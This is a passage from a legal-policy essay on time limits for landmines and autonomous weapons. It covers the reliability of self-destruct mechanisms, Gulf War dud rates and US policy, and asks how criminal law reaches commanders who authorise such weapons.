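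On land, states first agreed on figures in 1996, in the technical annex to Amended Protocol II. Every anti-personnel mine that an army scatters from a distance must have a self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up automatically, and a back-up called self-deactivation, in which an essential part such as the battery runs out irreversibly. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of reaching the ground, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless they lie in a fenced and guarded area.

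If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be live on day 30 and up to 10 on day 120. If the main mechanism misses 1,000, the back-up has to disable 990 of them, so it must be 99 per cent reliable. If the main mechanism misses only 200, the back-up has to disable 190, and 95 per cent is enough. These percentages apply to the mines whose main mechanism has failed. A manufacturer who tested the back-up on ordinary mines might overestimate its reliability, because a single defect could affect both mechanisms.

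The annex sets no limit for the period between day 30 and day 120. In the worst case it permits, all 10,000 mines are live for the first 30 days and 1,000 of them stay live for another 90. The first period adds up to 300,000 days of exposure to a live mine and the second to 90,000, so nearly a quarter of the total exposure would come after the 30-day time limit.

Neither self-deactivation nor self-destruction is harmless. A mine with a dead battery still contains its explosive, and a deminer cannot see that the battery is dead. A mine that self-destructs explodes, and people living nearby are unlikely to know when it will. The party that lays scattered mines must record their self-destruction times, but it need not share the record while the fighting lasts.

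The annex regulates how manufacturers design and build the mines. An officer who scatters a compliant type has probably not breached the annex just because an unusually large number failed in deep mud. The party that laid the mines is still responsible for all of them under Article 3(2).

Anti-vehicle mines have no such figures. Article 6(3) requires scattered ones to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". Hand-laid ones, like those on the farmer's road, need no timer. China's delegate, Sha Zukang, said on the day of adoption that the article did not prohibit scattered anti-vehicle mines that lacked an effective mechanism. The word "feasible" supports his reading for an army that cannot obtain such mechanisms. If he meant that even an army that could easily fit them may leave them out, the article would require almost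 nothing.

### The dispute over "smart" mines

Supporters called mines with timers "smart", and many people at the 1996 conference disliked the word. According to the United Nations record of the closing meeting, the Secretary-General complained in a message about attempts to separate "good" mines from "bad" ones. He said that "no mechanism, no contraption, could legitimize a weapon" that caused such appalling and random suffering. A timer reduces suffering, but while the mine is live it strikes as randomly as any other, so his objection applies however well the timer works.

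India feared that the rules would legitimise smart mines in civil wars. It also thought that limited restrictions in those wars would be hard to monitor and enforce, especially when one side was not a party to the convention. Mexico complained that smart mines cost more. If so, poorer armies had a reason to use the nine-year deferral, during which their scattered mines needed only one of the two mechanisms.

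Croatia, which still had mines from a recent war, regretted that negotiators had lowered the required effectiveness to 90 per cent, though it did not reject the technical approach. With 10,000 mines, a 99 per cent rule would have left at most 100 live on day 30 instead of 1,000.

Brazil considered early self-destruction one of the conference's main achievements, though it wanted national quality controls on the mechanisms. Before the new standard took effect, Pakistan reported that it had frozen an entire programme to produce a type of scattered mine because it expected the mines to fail the requirements.

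The ICRC's president had feared that armies would lay more mines if they thought the mines were safer. If timers fail at the maximum rate, an army that lays ten times as many mines because they have timers will have as many live mines on day 30 as if it had laid the original number without timers.

### The American case for short-lived mines

The United States accepted the 1996 standard, stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty and has since relied on short-lived mines. Its policy on where to use them has changed repeatedly. According to FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group, the first Trump administration removed geographic limits in 2020 and moved the decision from civilian leaders to combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or field. Officials defended the change by saying that an anti-personnel mine had a six-in-a-million chance of still being active after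 its set period (The Washington Times, 2020). The Biden administration restored most of the limits in 2022, but two years later it agreed to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines to slow the Russian advance, according to *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024).

The current rules are in a memo of 2 December 2025 from the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues in the memo that mines protect outnumbered troops, keep the enemy from outflanking them, and push attackers into range of American firepower, while requiring fewer soldiers and less ammunition. He says that reliable short-lived mines avoid the long-term hazard of persistent ones and so mitigate the humanitarian risk "appropriately". Short-lived mines also suit an army that expects to advance, since its own troops may later have to cross the same ground.

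The interim policy attached to the memo is stricter than the protocol in one important way, because it requires every American mine, including hand-laid and anti-vehicle ones, to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up. In other ways the policy is looser than the rules it replaced. Combatant commanders may use the mines anywhere in the world, in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and need to notify the secretary only afterwards. This at least makes the authoriser clear, although a commander may be thousands of kilometres from the road and know little about its traffic.

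Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, or by early March 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has adopted one, and the interim policy applies until it does.

### Duds in Kuwait

The American case depends heavily on how often the timers fail. The largest combat test was the 1991 Gulf War, when US aircraft and artillery scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002). Most American types could be set to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon put their self-destruct reliability at 99.99 per cent, citing proving-ground tests in which none of nearly 67,000 mines stayed live. By the usual statistical standard, that result is good evidence that fewer than about one in 22,000 stays live on a test range.

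At the failure rate the Pentagon gave, about 12 of the 118,000 mines should have failed in the Gulf. Kuwait hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, to clear one of the battlefield's seven sectors, and the company reported finding 1,977 failed mines there.

The Department of Defense called the company's data unreliable. It pointed out that the company had reported 746 failed RAAM anti-tank mines when US forces had fired only 432. This is a serious error somewhere, but it does not explain the whole gap. Excluding all RAAM mines leaves 1,231 reported failures, about a hundred times as many as expected. GAO noted that the department offered no figures of its own. The department's mine programme manager had visited the clearance work and thought the company's records thorough and accurate. Some officials speculated that US forces had scattered many thousands more mines than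 they reported, which would make the failure rate lower than it looks.

A 1998 Army field manual gives another figure, warning that 2 to 5 per cent of scattered mines fail to self-destruct as intended. The table shows each rate applied to 10,000 mines. If the counts are right, the Kuwaiti figures are minimums, because they cover only one sector.

| Basis for the rate | Failed to self-destruct | Left from 10,000 mines |
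|---|---|---|
| Maximum under Amended Protocol II | 10% | 1,000 |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 2–5% | 200–500 |
| Clearance of one Kuwaiti sector | 1.7% | 168 |
| The same, without the disputed RAAM mines | 1.0% | 104 |
| Pentagon claim | 0.01% | 1 |

Even the Kuwaiti rate is well within the 10 per cent that the protocol permits, although six more sectors and the Iraqi battlefield could have raised it. A failed mine is also not always live. When the Army tested 564 mines of its Volcano system, 66 failed in some way. Testers classed only one of those as a hazardous dud, and another 24 had never armed.

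The company's staff treated every mine they found in Kuwait as dangerous. Some thought they had seen air-dropped Gator mines explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war. The batteries may have outlasted their 120 days, but the staff suspected the desert heat, which might also set off the explosive in a mine with a dead battery.

For a commander, the manual probably matters more than the proving-ground tests. An officer whose handbook warns of failures of 2 to 5 per cent cannot claim to be surprised if a child finds a live mine the day after the timers run out. The Army also knew that sand, snow, slopes and vegetation make the mines less reliable, and one Army document advised against using them to block roads because they tend to malfunction on hard surfaces.

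People on the ground also need to know when the time limit ends. The Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, according to an Army review, and American units later drove through minefields they had not known about. According to a Pentagon fact sheet, it was "next to impossible" to obtain the mines' locations and timer settings and pass them on to ground commanders. Kuwaiti farmers had little chance of learning when the mines would expire, since even the American army could not find out.

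The Pentagon also gave GAO no evidence that the mines had killed any Iraqi soldiers, destroyed equipment or restricted enemy movements during the war. Records were patchy, so the mines may have achieved something. But a commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm against a concrete military advantage, and in this case nobody could document one.

### Day two and day twenty

Even a perfectly reliable timer would only limit how long the commander's judgement has to remain correct. A timer set for 15 days would not protect a civilian who arrived on day two.

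Something like this may have happened in Iran in March 2026. According to TWZ, the Iranian news agency Tasnim reported that aircraft had dropped explosive packages near Shiraz, especially around the village of Kafari, and that several people had died. The photographs appeared to show BLU-91/B mines, the anti-tank half of the Gator system, whose average minefield covers about 13 hectares. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment, but the United States is the only party to the war known to have the system. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that these mines respond to the magnetic signature of a large vehicle but sometimes go off when civilians move them. Tasnim reported the deaths together with the drop, so if the report is accurate, the timers had probably not run out, and better timers would not have prevented the deaths.

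The self-destruct timer can also kill people. American scattered mines self-destruct after 80 to 100 per cent of their set time, so a 15-day mine may explode at any point between days 12 and 15. If it kills someone, the commander cannot blame a sensor for mistaking a tractor for a tank, because nothing triggered the sensor. The commander ordered an explosion at a roughly known time and place, and would have to explain what anyone did to keep people away.

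The 30-day limit on the mines in the farmer's road worked as intended, but the farmer died on day 20, before it expired. The commander's judgement on day 1 had to cover the harvest, and a limit that ended after the harvest did not make that judgement easier. A 15-day limit would probably have saved this farmer. But if the soldiers had laid 40 mines that failed at the rate in the Army manual, one or two might still have been live on day 20.

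Time limits are most useful when the commander knows that civilians will come later. If the villagers have fled and cannot return for three weeks, or the harvest starts on day ten, a 48-hour setting removes most of the risk to civilians. A time limit also makes the commander's choice easier to examine afterwards. A commander who knew when the harvest would start and chose thirty days, when two would have stopped the enemy column, has to justify the longer setting.

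An army can also get around a time limit by laying more mines when the old ones expire. The American policy limits the life of each mine, but not how long a stretch of ground may stay mined. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army is testing an autonomous version of the Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres (about 13 hectares). At the manual's failure rate, each full load would leave roughly 19 to 48 mines that had not destroyed themselves. Relaying does require somebody to decide again, which helps if that person checks who has moved back into the area, though with an autonomous dispenser fewer soldiers would be there to notice.

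### When an autonomous weapon must stop

The Pentagon sets a different kind of limit. An autonomous weapon must stop or ask an operator if it cannot finish within the time and area the commander intended. Directive 3000.09, as excerpted by the ICRC, requires tests to provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will do this. For weapons that need senior review, officials must also check the design before formal development begins.

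The directive sets no maximum time limit, so the limit is whatever the commander intends, whether ten minutes or three months. Because the directive excludes mines, American policy now treats a mine and an autonomous gun on the same road differently. The mine must destroy itself within 30 days but does not have to request human input. The gun could remain active for 90 days if its approval covered such use, but would then have to stop or request human input.

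A time limit is easier to build into a machine than a limit on area. An internal clock keeps running when the enemy jams every signal, whereas a drone that relies on satellite navigation may leave its permitted area without detecting the error. But a clock is a rough substitute for knowing what is happening around the weapon. Even an hour may be too long in a town where people are coming out of their shelters, though a week may be safe in an empty desert.

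The 1907 rule suggests a stricter test for weapons that move. A drone that has lost its radio link resembles a drifting mine, so a treaty could require it to become harmless within a fixed time of losing contact. A gun fixed beside a road is more like an anchored mine, and the equivalent rule would disable it if someone moved it. Armies would resist the rule for drones, because they want autonomy largely so that weapons can keep fighting after the enemy cuts the link. A short grace period might still let a drone finish an attack on a column that its operator had already seen.

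The ICRC wants binding limits on duration, but in its view a feature such as self-deactivation does not "in and of itself" satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. A timer does not warn civilians or show a commander who lives nearby, and a commander who relied on one without asking about the harvest would have skipped the precaution most likely to save the farmer. Hegseth's memo puts more weight on timers than the ICRC would, but it does not really contradict this view, because it lists feasible precautions and advance warning as separate obligations.

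For weapons that nobody can supervise, the ICRC's fallback is a mechanism, with a back-up, that disables the weapon when it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched". The wording closely follows the protocol's rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines and has the same weakness, which is that a timer cannot detect when a military purpose has ended. If the enemy column surrenders on day five, a weapon with a thirty-day timer will stay active beside the road for another 25 days, when only civilians are left to trigger it.

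A radio switch deals with this better, if someone is able to use it. The interim American policy encourages the armed services to buy, where feasible and affordable, area-denial weapons that soldiers can switch on remotely when a threat is near and switch off when it has passed.

The directive's other option, asking an operator for more input, could make a time limit prompt a new decision. Suppose the weapons on the farmer's road prompt an operator on day ten to choose whether they continue. If the operator sees only the battery level and remaining ammunition, pressing "yes" just extends a decision someone else made before the harvest began. If the operator also has to review ten days of recorded traffic and call the nearest village, they will probably find out about the tractors. An operator who then lets the weapons continue has much less excuse than the commander had on day one.

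## Does criminal law reach the authoriser?

An operator who reviews ten days of traffic and still leaves the weapons on may deserve blame, but prosecutors have to link a particular person to a particular crime. They could argue that the authoriser committed or ordered the crime (direct liability) or let subordinates commit it (command responsibility). A careless order to arm a weapon often fits neither.

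### The attack and the state of mind

For direct liability, prosecutors must prove a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking direct part in hostilities. In wars between states, the statute also covers intentional attacks on civilian objects, and attacks launched knowing that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" relative to the military advantage. Additional Protocol I contains similar crimes but requires that the attacker act "wilfully" and that the attack kill or seriously injure someone.

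Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind, which on the farmer's road would look like this:

- Direct intent: the commander wants the weapons to kill farmers.
- Indirect intent: the commander wants to stop tanks, but is virtually certain that the weapons will hit farmers too.
- Recklessness: the commander realises that the weapons may hit a farmer and takes that risk without justification. Many European legal systems have a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a likely result and accepts it.
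- Negligence: the commander never thinks about farmers, although a careful officer would have.

In their SIPRI report *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain that both treaties cover direct and indirect intent but not negligence. Whether they cover recklessness is disputed. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I counts recklessness as wilful, and international tribunals have agreed. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal seems to have required intent only for the attack itself. On Gaeta's reading, recklessness about whether the people under attack were civilians was enough.

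The ICC's general rule is stricter. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge", so a person must mean to cause a result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's appeal judges have read that phrase to mean virtual certainty. Many scholars conclude that recklessness is not enough, though some think the word "intentionally" in the definitions of the war crimes may set a different standard. States can try breaches of Additional Protocol I in their own courts, so whether a reckless commander is guilty of a war crime may depend on which court tries the case.

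Article 14 of Amended Protocol II requires states to prevent and suppress all violations, but it also uses the word "wilfully", expressly requiring penal sanctions only for wilfully killing or seriously injuring civilians. An officer who keeps no minefield records or lets a fence fall down may face only military discipline. The wording resembles the list of grave breaches in the Geneva Conventions, so the negotiators probably wanted to require prosecution only for conduct that states already treated as a serious war crime. The protocol does not define "wilfully", but if the word means what it means in Additional Protocol I, Article 14 covers a reckless mine-layer but not one who was merely careless.

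### Who attacked the farmer?

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon could carry out a prohibited act, such as an attack on civilians, but could not have a guilty mind. The person who deployed it would be directly liable only if they meant to commit a crime. If the weapon attacked civilians in a way nobody foresaw, no single person or machine would have both committed the act and had a guilty mind. Human Rights Watch adds that even a deliberate crime might be hard to prove, because operators and programmers could blame each other.

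Gaeta argues instead that whoever uses the weapon for an attack performs that attack, even if the software picks the wrong target. She relies on the Elements of Crimes, the ICC's guide to the offences in its statute, which lists as separate requirements that the accused directed an attack and that the object of the attack was civilian. If "directed" already meant "aimed at civilians", the second requirement would be unnecessary. On this view, the people who used the road weapons attacked the tractor, just as gunners attack the house that their faulty shell hits.

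This fits how most people think about mines. Nobody would say that a pressure plate attacked a passer-by, or that the passer-by attacked himself. Gaeta also mentions an American court that convicted a driver whose Tesla was steering itself when it ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. But that driver was supposed to be supervising the car, so the case is less relevant to a commander who was allowed to leave a weapon unattended.

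Human Rights Watch can reply that identifying the attacker does little to help prosecutors, and Gaeta accepts that the main difficulty will be the state of mind. Jain's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (2021) describes the same difficulty for cyber weapons. If an algorithm carries out the conduct, or a person relies on one, there may be no human with the state of mind the crime requires. In such cases, Jain would enforce the law against the warring party.

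The argument about the act also works better for users than for designers. Gaeta points out that programmers usually work in peacetime, without any particular war in mind, whereas a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. Prosecutors could try to charge a designer with assisting someone else's crime, but the Rome Statute requires that the help be given "for the purpose of facilitating" that crime. This rules out an engineer who merely failed to account for tractors.

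### How much the authoriser must foresee

Most of the scholarly debate is about commanders who knew that something might go wrong. The Rome Statute has no general crime of indiscriminate attack, so prosecutors may have to treat a badly controlled attack as an attack on civilians. Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, asks what state of mind that crime requires. According to Gaeta, courts can punish most indiscriminate attacks if they read "intentionally" to include at least the most serious risk-taking, but most of those attacks will fall outside the statute if courts insist on real intent.

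Bo doubts that even the broader reading would help in most cases. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she argues that autonomy changes the conditions in which people think and decide, so they may not form even the weaker kinds of intent. An operator with a few seconds to check a machine's suggestion may trust it without noticing the risk, and so cannot have accepted that risk.

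This is a strong argument about operators, but it applies less well to the commander who authorised the weapons on the farmer's road. Bo writes about semi-autonomous weapons and software that helps people choose targets. In both cases, the person and the machine work together during the attack. The commander had time on day one to read the test results and ask about the harvest. If those results showed that the weapons fired at tractors, it would be hard to blame the commander's state of mind on the machine.

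Learning systems raise a different problem, because they can be reliable without being predictable. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, distinguishes reliability, meaning how consistently a system performs its task, from predictability, meaning how precisely people can anticipate what it will do. Greipl worries that even someone who sets out to commit a crime with such a system might not know that it would cause a particular result. This uncertainty seems a bigger obstacle for crimes defined by their results than for the ICC's crime of attacking civilians, which does not require anyone to die. A person who wants the result also appears to meet Article 30's definition of intent, since they mean to cause it.

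Bo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect the authoriser to know everything, because commanders have to rely on testers and legal reviewers. But those reviewers can set out in the weapon's manual when its use would be lawful. If they write "not near farmland" and the commander puts the weapon beside a wheat field, prosecutors can use that choice as evidence of intent or knowledge. Such evidence is useful even under the stricter reading of the Rome Statute, because it helps prove the required state of mind without lowering the standard.

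Carelessness is harder to prosecute. International law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but failing to take them is not in itself a war crime under Additional Protocol I or the Rome Statute, as Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out. At most, prosecutors can use the failure to help show that a commander meant to hit civilians. Bo and colleagues want states to clarify what intent, knowledge and care they expect from each person involved. That would make negligence easier to prove, but states would still need a law making it a crime.

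Some states already punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others leave carelessness to military discipline. Ordinary laws on negligent killing may also apply, though lawful combatants generally have immunity from domestic prosecution for violence that complies with the law of war. A commander who failed to take feasible precautions has not complied with that law, so the immunity might not protect them.

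### A weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility seems to offer a way around these problems because it requires less knowledge. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a superior is responsible only if a subordinate commits a crime or is about to, and the superior knows or has reason to know of it but fails to take the available steps to prevent or punish it. The Yugoslavia tribunal required the superior to have information alarming enough to prompt an inquiry. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known", which may oblige commanders to go looking for information.

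Some lawyers have therefore suggested treating the weapon as the subordinate. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that commanders control autonomous cyber weapons much as they control soldiers, because they can redirect them, confine them to an area or withdraw them. In their view, it is enough that the machine carries out the prohibited act, even though it cannot have a guilty mind. They compare this to a soldier who escapes punishment because of an excuse such as diminished mental capacity. Some scholars think the soldier's superior can still be liable for failing to prevent the act.

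In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) rejects the comparison between autonomous weapons and subordinates. Commanders can redirect or withdraw any weapon, including a howitzer, but that control does not make it a subordinate. Commanders also have a duty to punish soldiers who commit crimes or report them for prosecution, and they cannot do either to a machine. Soldiers can also lack a guilty mind, but Spadaro replies that this happens only in exceptional cases, whereas machines always lack one.

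Mines illustrate Spadaro's point, because an officer can map a minefield, fence it and order engineers to clear it, but cannot train a mine in the law of war or court-martial it. A weapon with a camera and a radio is easier to control than a mine, but it is still a tool and not a person.

Human Rights Watch reaches a similar conclusion in *Mind the Gap*. It argues that command responsibility would fail even if the weapon were treated as a subordinate, because the weapon cannot commit a complete crime and its commander may not know what it will do, may be unable to stop it in time and cannot punish it. Spadaro responds that the doctrine still applies to people. If an operator deliberately sends a weapon against civilians and a superior knowingly does nothing, the superior can be liable in the usual way. A captain can likewise be liable for knowingly doing nothing when soldiers under his command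 mine a village well.

But Spadaro acknowledges a large limit to this answer. A superior is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the operator lacked the guilty mind because the weapon did something unexpected, there was no crime for the superior to prevent. The doctrine's lower standard of knowledge applies only to the superior, so it does not make the superior liable when everyone further down the chain was merely careless.

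The legal position changes after the first mistake. Suppose one of the road weapons destroys an empty tractor on day five. The operator may have committed no crime, but according to Spadaro, the operator and the superior are now on notice. If the operator keeps using the weapon with the required state of mind, and the superior allows it, both may be liable for the next strike. To avoid liability, the superior might have to shut the system down until someone has fixed it.

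Human Rights Watch asks whether a mistake by one weapon would put commanders on notice about that weapon alone or about every weapon with the same software. It would make sense to include the others, because identical systems are likely to share the same flaw. A single report could then put a commander in another province on notice, if it arrived. Armies that want commanders to learn from such mistakes would have to circulate reports quickly. Until the first report, however, the gap that Human Rights Watch describes remains, because prosecutors can charge a soldier who commits a crime even if the commander suspected nothing, but they cannot charge a weapon.

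Courts have also found it hard to convict commanders who were far from the crimes. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, over murders, rapes and looting by his troops in the Central African Republic. Two years later its appeal judges acquitted him, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what he could do from another country. An officer who authorises weapons from a distant headquarters might raise the same defence.

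### A stricter duty to supervise

Peter Margulies, an American law professor, has proposed adapting command responsibility to autonomous weapons through a standard he calls "dynamic diligence". Commanders would need to understand the technology, regularly reassess the weapon's behaviour, and adjust the limits on how long it operates, how far it goes and how much civilian harm it may cause. Commanders who neglected these duties could be liable for what the weapon did.

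An article published by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, suggests a related rule. It would require continuous human monitoring of every autonomous weapon in combat. If a weapon did something unlawful, the law would presume that the commander in charge of monitoring it had been negligent. The commander would probably then have to show that they had taken care.

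Both proposals would help where existing law is weakest. The army holds the test reports, the messages and the weapon's logs, so the commander can show what happened much more easily than a farmer's family can. Under a duty to keep checking, the commander also could not rely for thirty days on a judgement made on day one.

The main objection to such changes is that they would punish people for things those people did not know. Spadaro thinks they would make whoever was nominally in control liable every time, contrary to the principle of no punishment without guilt. This is a stronger objection to automatic liability than to Margulies's standard, because a commander who never checks on an armed weapon has done something wrong. States could also create a lesser offence of failing to supervise a weapon, with a lower sentence, instead of convicting the commander of a war crime. That would not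 satisfy victims' families who wanted a war crimes conviction, but the charge would more accurately describe what the commander did.

### Few prosecutions over mines

Mine law has had penal provisions since the 1990s, but courts seem to have convicted very few people for laying mines. Some convictions that involve mines are for other crimes. In 2012 a Serbian court convicted 14 former soldiers and paramilitaries of crimes committed in 1991 in the Croatian village of Lovas, as Newsday's *Ex-Serb soldiers sentenced for war crimes* reported. Judges said that 22 civilians died after fighters forced them into a mined clover field, according to the Washington Examiner's *14 ex-soldiers jailed in Serbia for war crimes*. A survivor told the court that the fighters had made the civilians sweep the grass with their feet. An appeal court later quashed the convictions, and a retrial ended in 2019 with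 eight of the men convicted.

The fighters at Lovas drove people onto mines at gunpoint, so their intent was not in doubt. The judges did not have to decide what a mine-layer could have foreseen about an unknown victim weeks later, which is the main question for the commander in the farmer's case.

Other cases come closer to reaching the authoriser. Colombia made the use of anti-personnel mines a crime in 2002, and in 2023 its peace tribunal charged former commanders of the FARC guerrillas with crimes that included laying mines. In Turkey, a general stood trial for causing deaths by negligence after a mine killed seven Turkish soldiers near Çukurca in 2009. That case shows that prosecutors can treat careless mine-laying as a crime under ordinary national law. It probably mattered that the victims were the army's own soldiers, whose families could put pressure on the authorities at home.

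Article 9 of the Mine Ban Treaty gives national prosecutors a broader basis for charges than Article 14 of Amended Protocol II does. Each member must take all appropriate measures, including penal sanctions, to prevent and suppress any activity that the treaty prohibits, by anyone or on any territory under its jurisdiction or control. Under national laws that implement this article, prosecutors can charge someone for using or stockpiling a banned mine even if it has hurt nobody, and they do not have to prove what the accused expected to happen to civilians. In Britain, the maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

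The United States has never joined that treaty, but it copied the wording of Article 14 into its War Crimes Act in 1997. American prosecutors first brought charges under the act in 2023, in a case unrelated to mines. They accused four men fighting for Russia of mistreating an American in Ukraine.

Switzerland and New Zealand complained in 1996 that the amended protocol's enforcement was weak. The protocol created no body to inspect minefields or investigate deaths, so prosecution depends largely on the state whose own forces laid the mines. That state may see little reason to prosecute its officers over mines laid to protect its border.

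International prosecutors have no specific mine offence either. The Rome Statute lets states list banned weapons in an annex, but they have never adopted one. In 2017 Belgium was proposing to make landmine use a crime under the statute, according to The Conversation's *Two decades after they were banned*. That December, states agreed to add biological weapons, weapons that injure with undetectable fragments, and blinding lasers, but not mines. Prosecutors can still charge an indiscriminate use of mines as an attack on civilians, but then they have to prove the accused's state of mind.

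The practical difficulties matter at least as much. A mine may explode years after the person who laid it has died or left the army, and many armed groups keep no records. Prosecutors with limited money also tend to prefer cases of massacre, torture and shelling, where they can more easily show who gave the order and why. The lack of convictions therefore doesn't show that most mine-laying was lawful.

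Autonomous weapons could remove some of these obstacles. A weapon that records its activation time, sensor readings and the operator's commands would make it much easier to identify the people involved. The logs might also show that the commander had opened the warning about tractors. But somebody has to preserve the logs and hand them over, and they cannot establish intent if the commander was only careless.

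### What the commander knew

The table applies the war crimes rules to the commander who armed weapons beside the farmer's road. It assumes a war between states and a strike that killed the farmer.

| What the commander knew or wanted on day one | War crime under Additional Protocol I? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to kill farmers | Yes | Yes |
| Was virtually certain that the weapons would hit tractors | Probably | Probably |
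| Saw a serious risk and had no good reason to take it | Probably | Disputed, probably not |
| Never asked about the harvest | No | No |
| Checked carefully and expected no civilians | No | No |

The commander in the top row could not avoid liability by giving the job to soldiers who knew nothing of the plan, because the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through someone else, whether or not that person is guilty.

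Traffic figures could help a court distinguish virtual certainty from mere risk. A commander who expected 1,000 civilian vehicles, and knew that the weapons would fire at 1 per cent of them, could be virtually certain that they would hit at least one. If an average of only one tractor a month used the road, the 63 per cent chance of hitting one over thirty days would be a serious risk, but few judges would call it virtual certainty. If the weapons had been limited to eight hours, the commander might not even have been reckless.

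Virtual certainty would not settle the case, because the law of war permits some civilian deaths that an attacker fully expects. The commander's lawyer could argue that the target was the road itself, since the United States says land can be a target, and that the farmer's death was incidental. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander knew the harm would be clearly excessive. Their case would be stronger under the ICRC's view that each strike is a separate attack, because the weapon attacked only a tractor on day twenty. No court appears to have decided which view applies to an autonomous weapon.

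Knowledge the commander gained later could matter more than what they knew on day one. Suppose the weapons hit an empty tractor on day twelve, and the commander heard about it and could have switched them off, but did nothing. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes an article in which Bo asks whether such a failure is itself a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to act. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, so the position under the Statute is less certain. Prosecutors would have an easier case if the commander had approved a request from the weapons to continue, because approval is an act.

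Command responsibility would become relevant if a subordinate of the commander committed a crime. An operator with a video link might recognise the farmer and deliberately let the weapon fire because of an old grudge. If the commander had heard this operator boast about killing civilians, or heard of such boasts, and had left the operator in charge anyway, the commander could be liable without having wanted the farmer dead. The doctrine could also apply to the commander's own superior. A general who learned that the commander was using the weapons to drive farmers off their land would have to stop it and have it investigated.

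None of this helps much if the commander read in a summary that the weapons had passed their tests, signed the order and never thought about the harvest. That is negligence at worst, and neither treaty makes negligence a war crime. A national court might still convict the commander of negligent killing, if its law allowed that and prosecutors were willing to bring the case. Otherwise the commander might face military discipline, and the farmer's family would have to seek compensation from the state.

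## What the autonomous-weapons talks took from the mine treaties

Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva copied some rules from the mine treaties almost word for word. They left out the rules on records, clearance, help for victims and criminal penalties, and their text does not yet bind any state. A new treaty could require states to keep the evidence that families and prosecutors need and to punish commanders who were merely careless.

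### Mines in the talks after 2013

People who had worked on the mine ban brought it into the debate on autonomous weapons from the start. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the mine campaign, was one of the founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in April 2013. Campaigners such as Docherty then compared autonomous weapons with banned mines when addressing CCW delegates.

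The United States drew a different lesson. In a 2018 working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy, it cited munitions that destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves as an example of automation that protects civilians. Amended Protocol II defines all three mechanisms. On this view, engineers can make an unattended weapon safer, so states need not prohibit it.

Other governments defined autonomous weapons in ways that excluded mines. Russia has described lethal autonomous weapons as unmanned devices "other than ordnance", and mines are ordnance. China's 2018 position paper excludes mines by requiring that the weapon learn from its surroundings and expand its own abilities, which no mine does. A mine would fit the paper's requirements that the weapon cannot be stopped once started and that it kills regardless of the circumstances or the target. Hardly any weapon in service would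 meet the full definition.

Supporters of new law often preferred precedents other than the mine treaties. Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed to cluster munitions and blinding lasers, which states banned by treaty even though some of them considered existing law adequate. The laser ban suited a CCW audience well because states had agreed on it inside the convention, while supporters of the mine ban had to negotiate outside it. Some of the vocabulary still came from the mine treaties. In 2021, ten states, including Argentina, Peru and the Philippines, asked for a protocol that would prohibit, among other things, "antipersonnel autonomous weapons systems".

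The expert group's mandate from 2024 was to formulate elements of an instrument, "taking into account the example of existing Protocols within the Convention", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That phrase covers Amended Protocol II but not the Mine Ban Treaty, which states concluded outside the CCW. This may be one reason why the group's drafts draw more on Amended Protocol II, the milder of the two.

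### The guiding principles of 2019

CCW states endorsed eleven guiding principles in November 2019, and two of them concern responsibility. Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this throughout a weapon's life cycle. Principle (d) requires states to ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Under other principles, the law of war applies in full, and states should conduct legal reviews of new weapons and avoid treating the technology as if it were human.

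The principles are not binding. They refer to a chain of command, which includes everyone from the operator to the general, so the farmer's family could not use them to work out which of these people should be held responsible. The mine protocol at least places duties on the party that employed the mines. But the principles also cover development, so they apply to the designer, who has no duties under the mine protocol.

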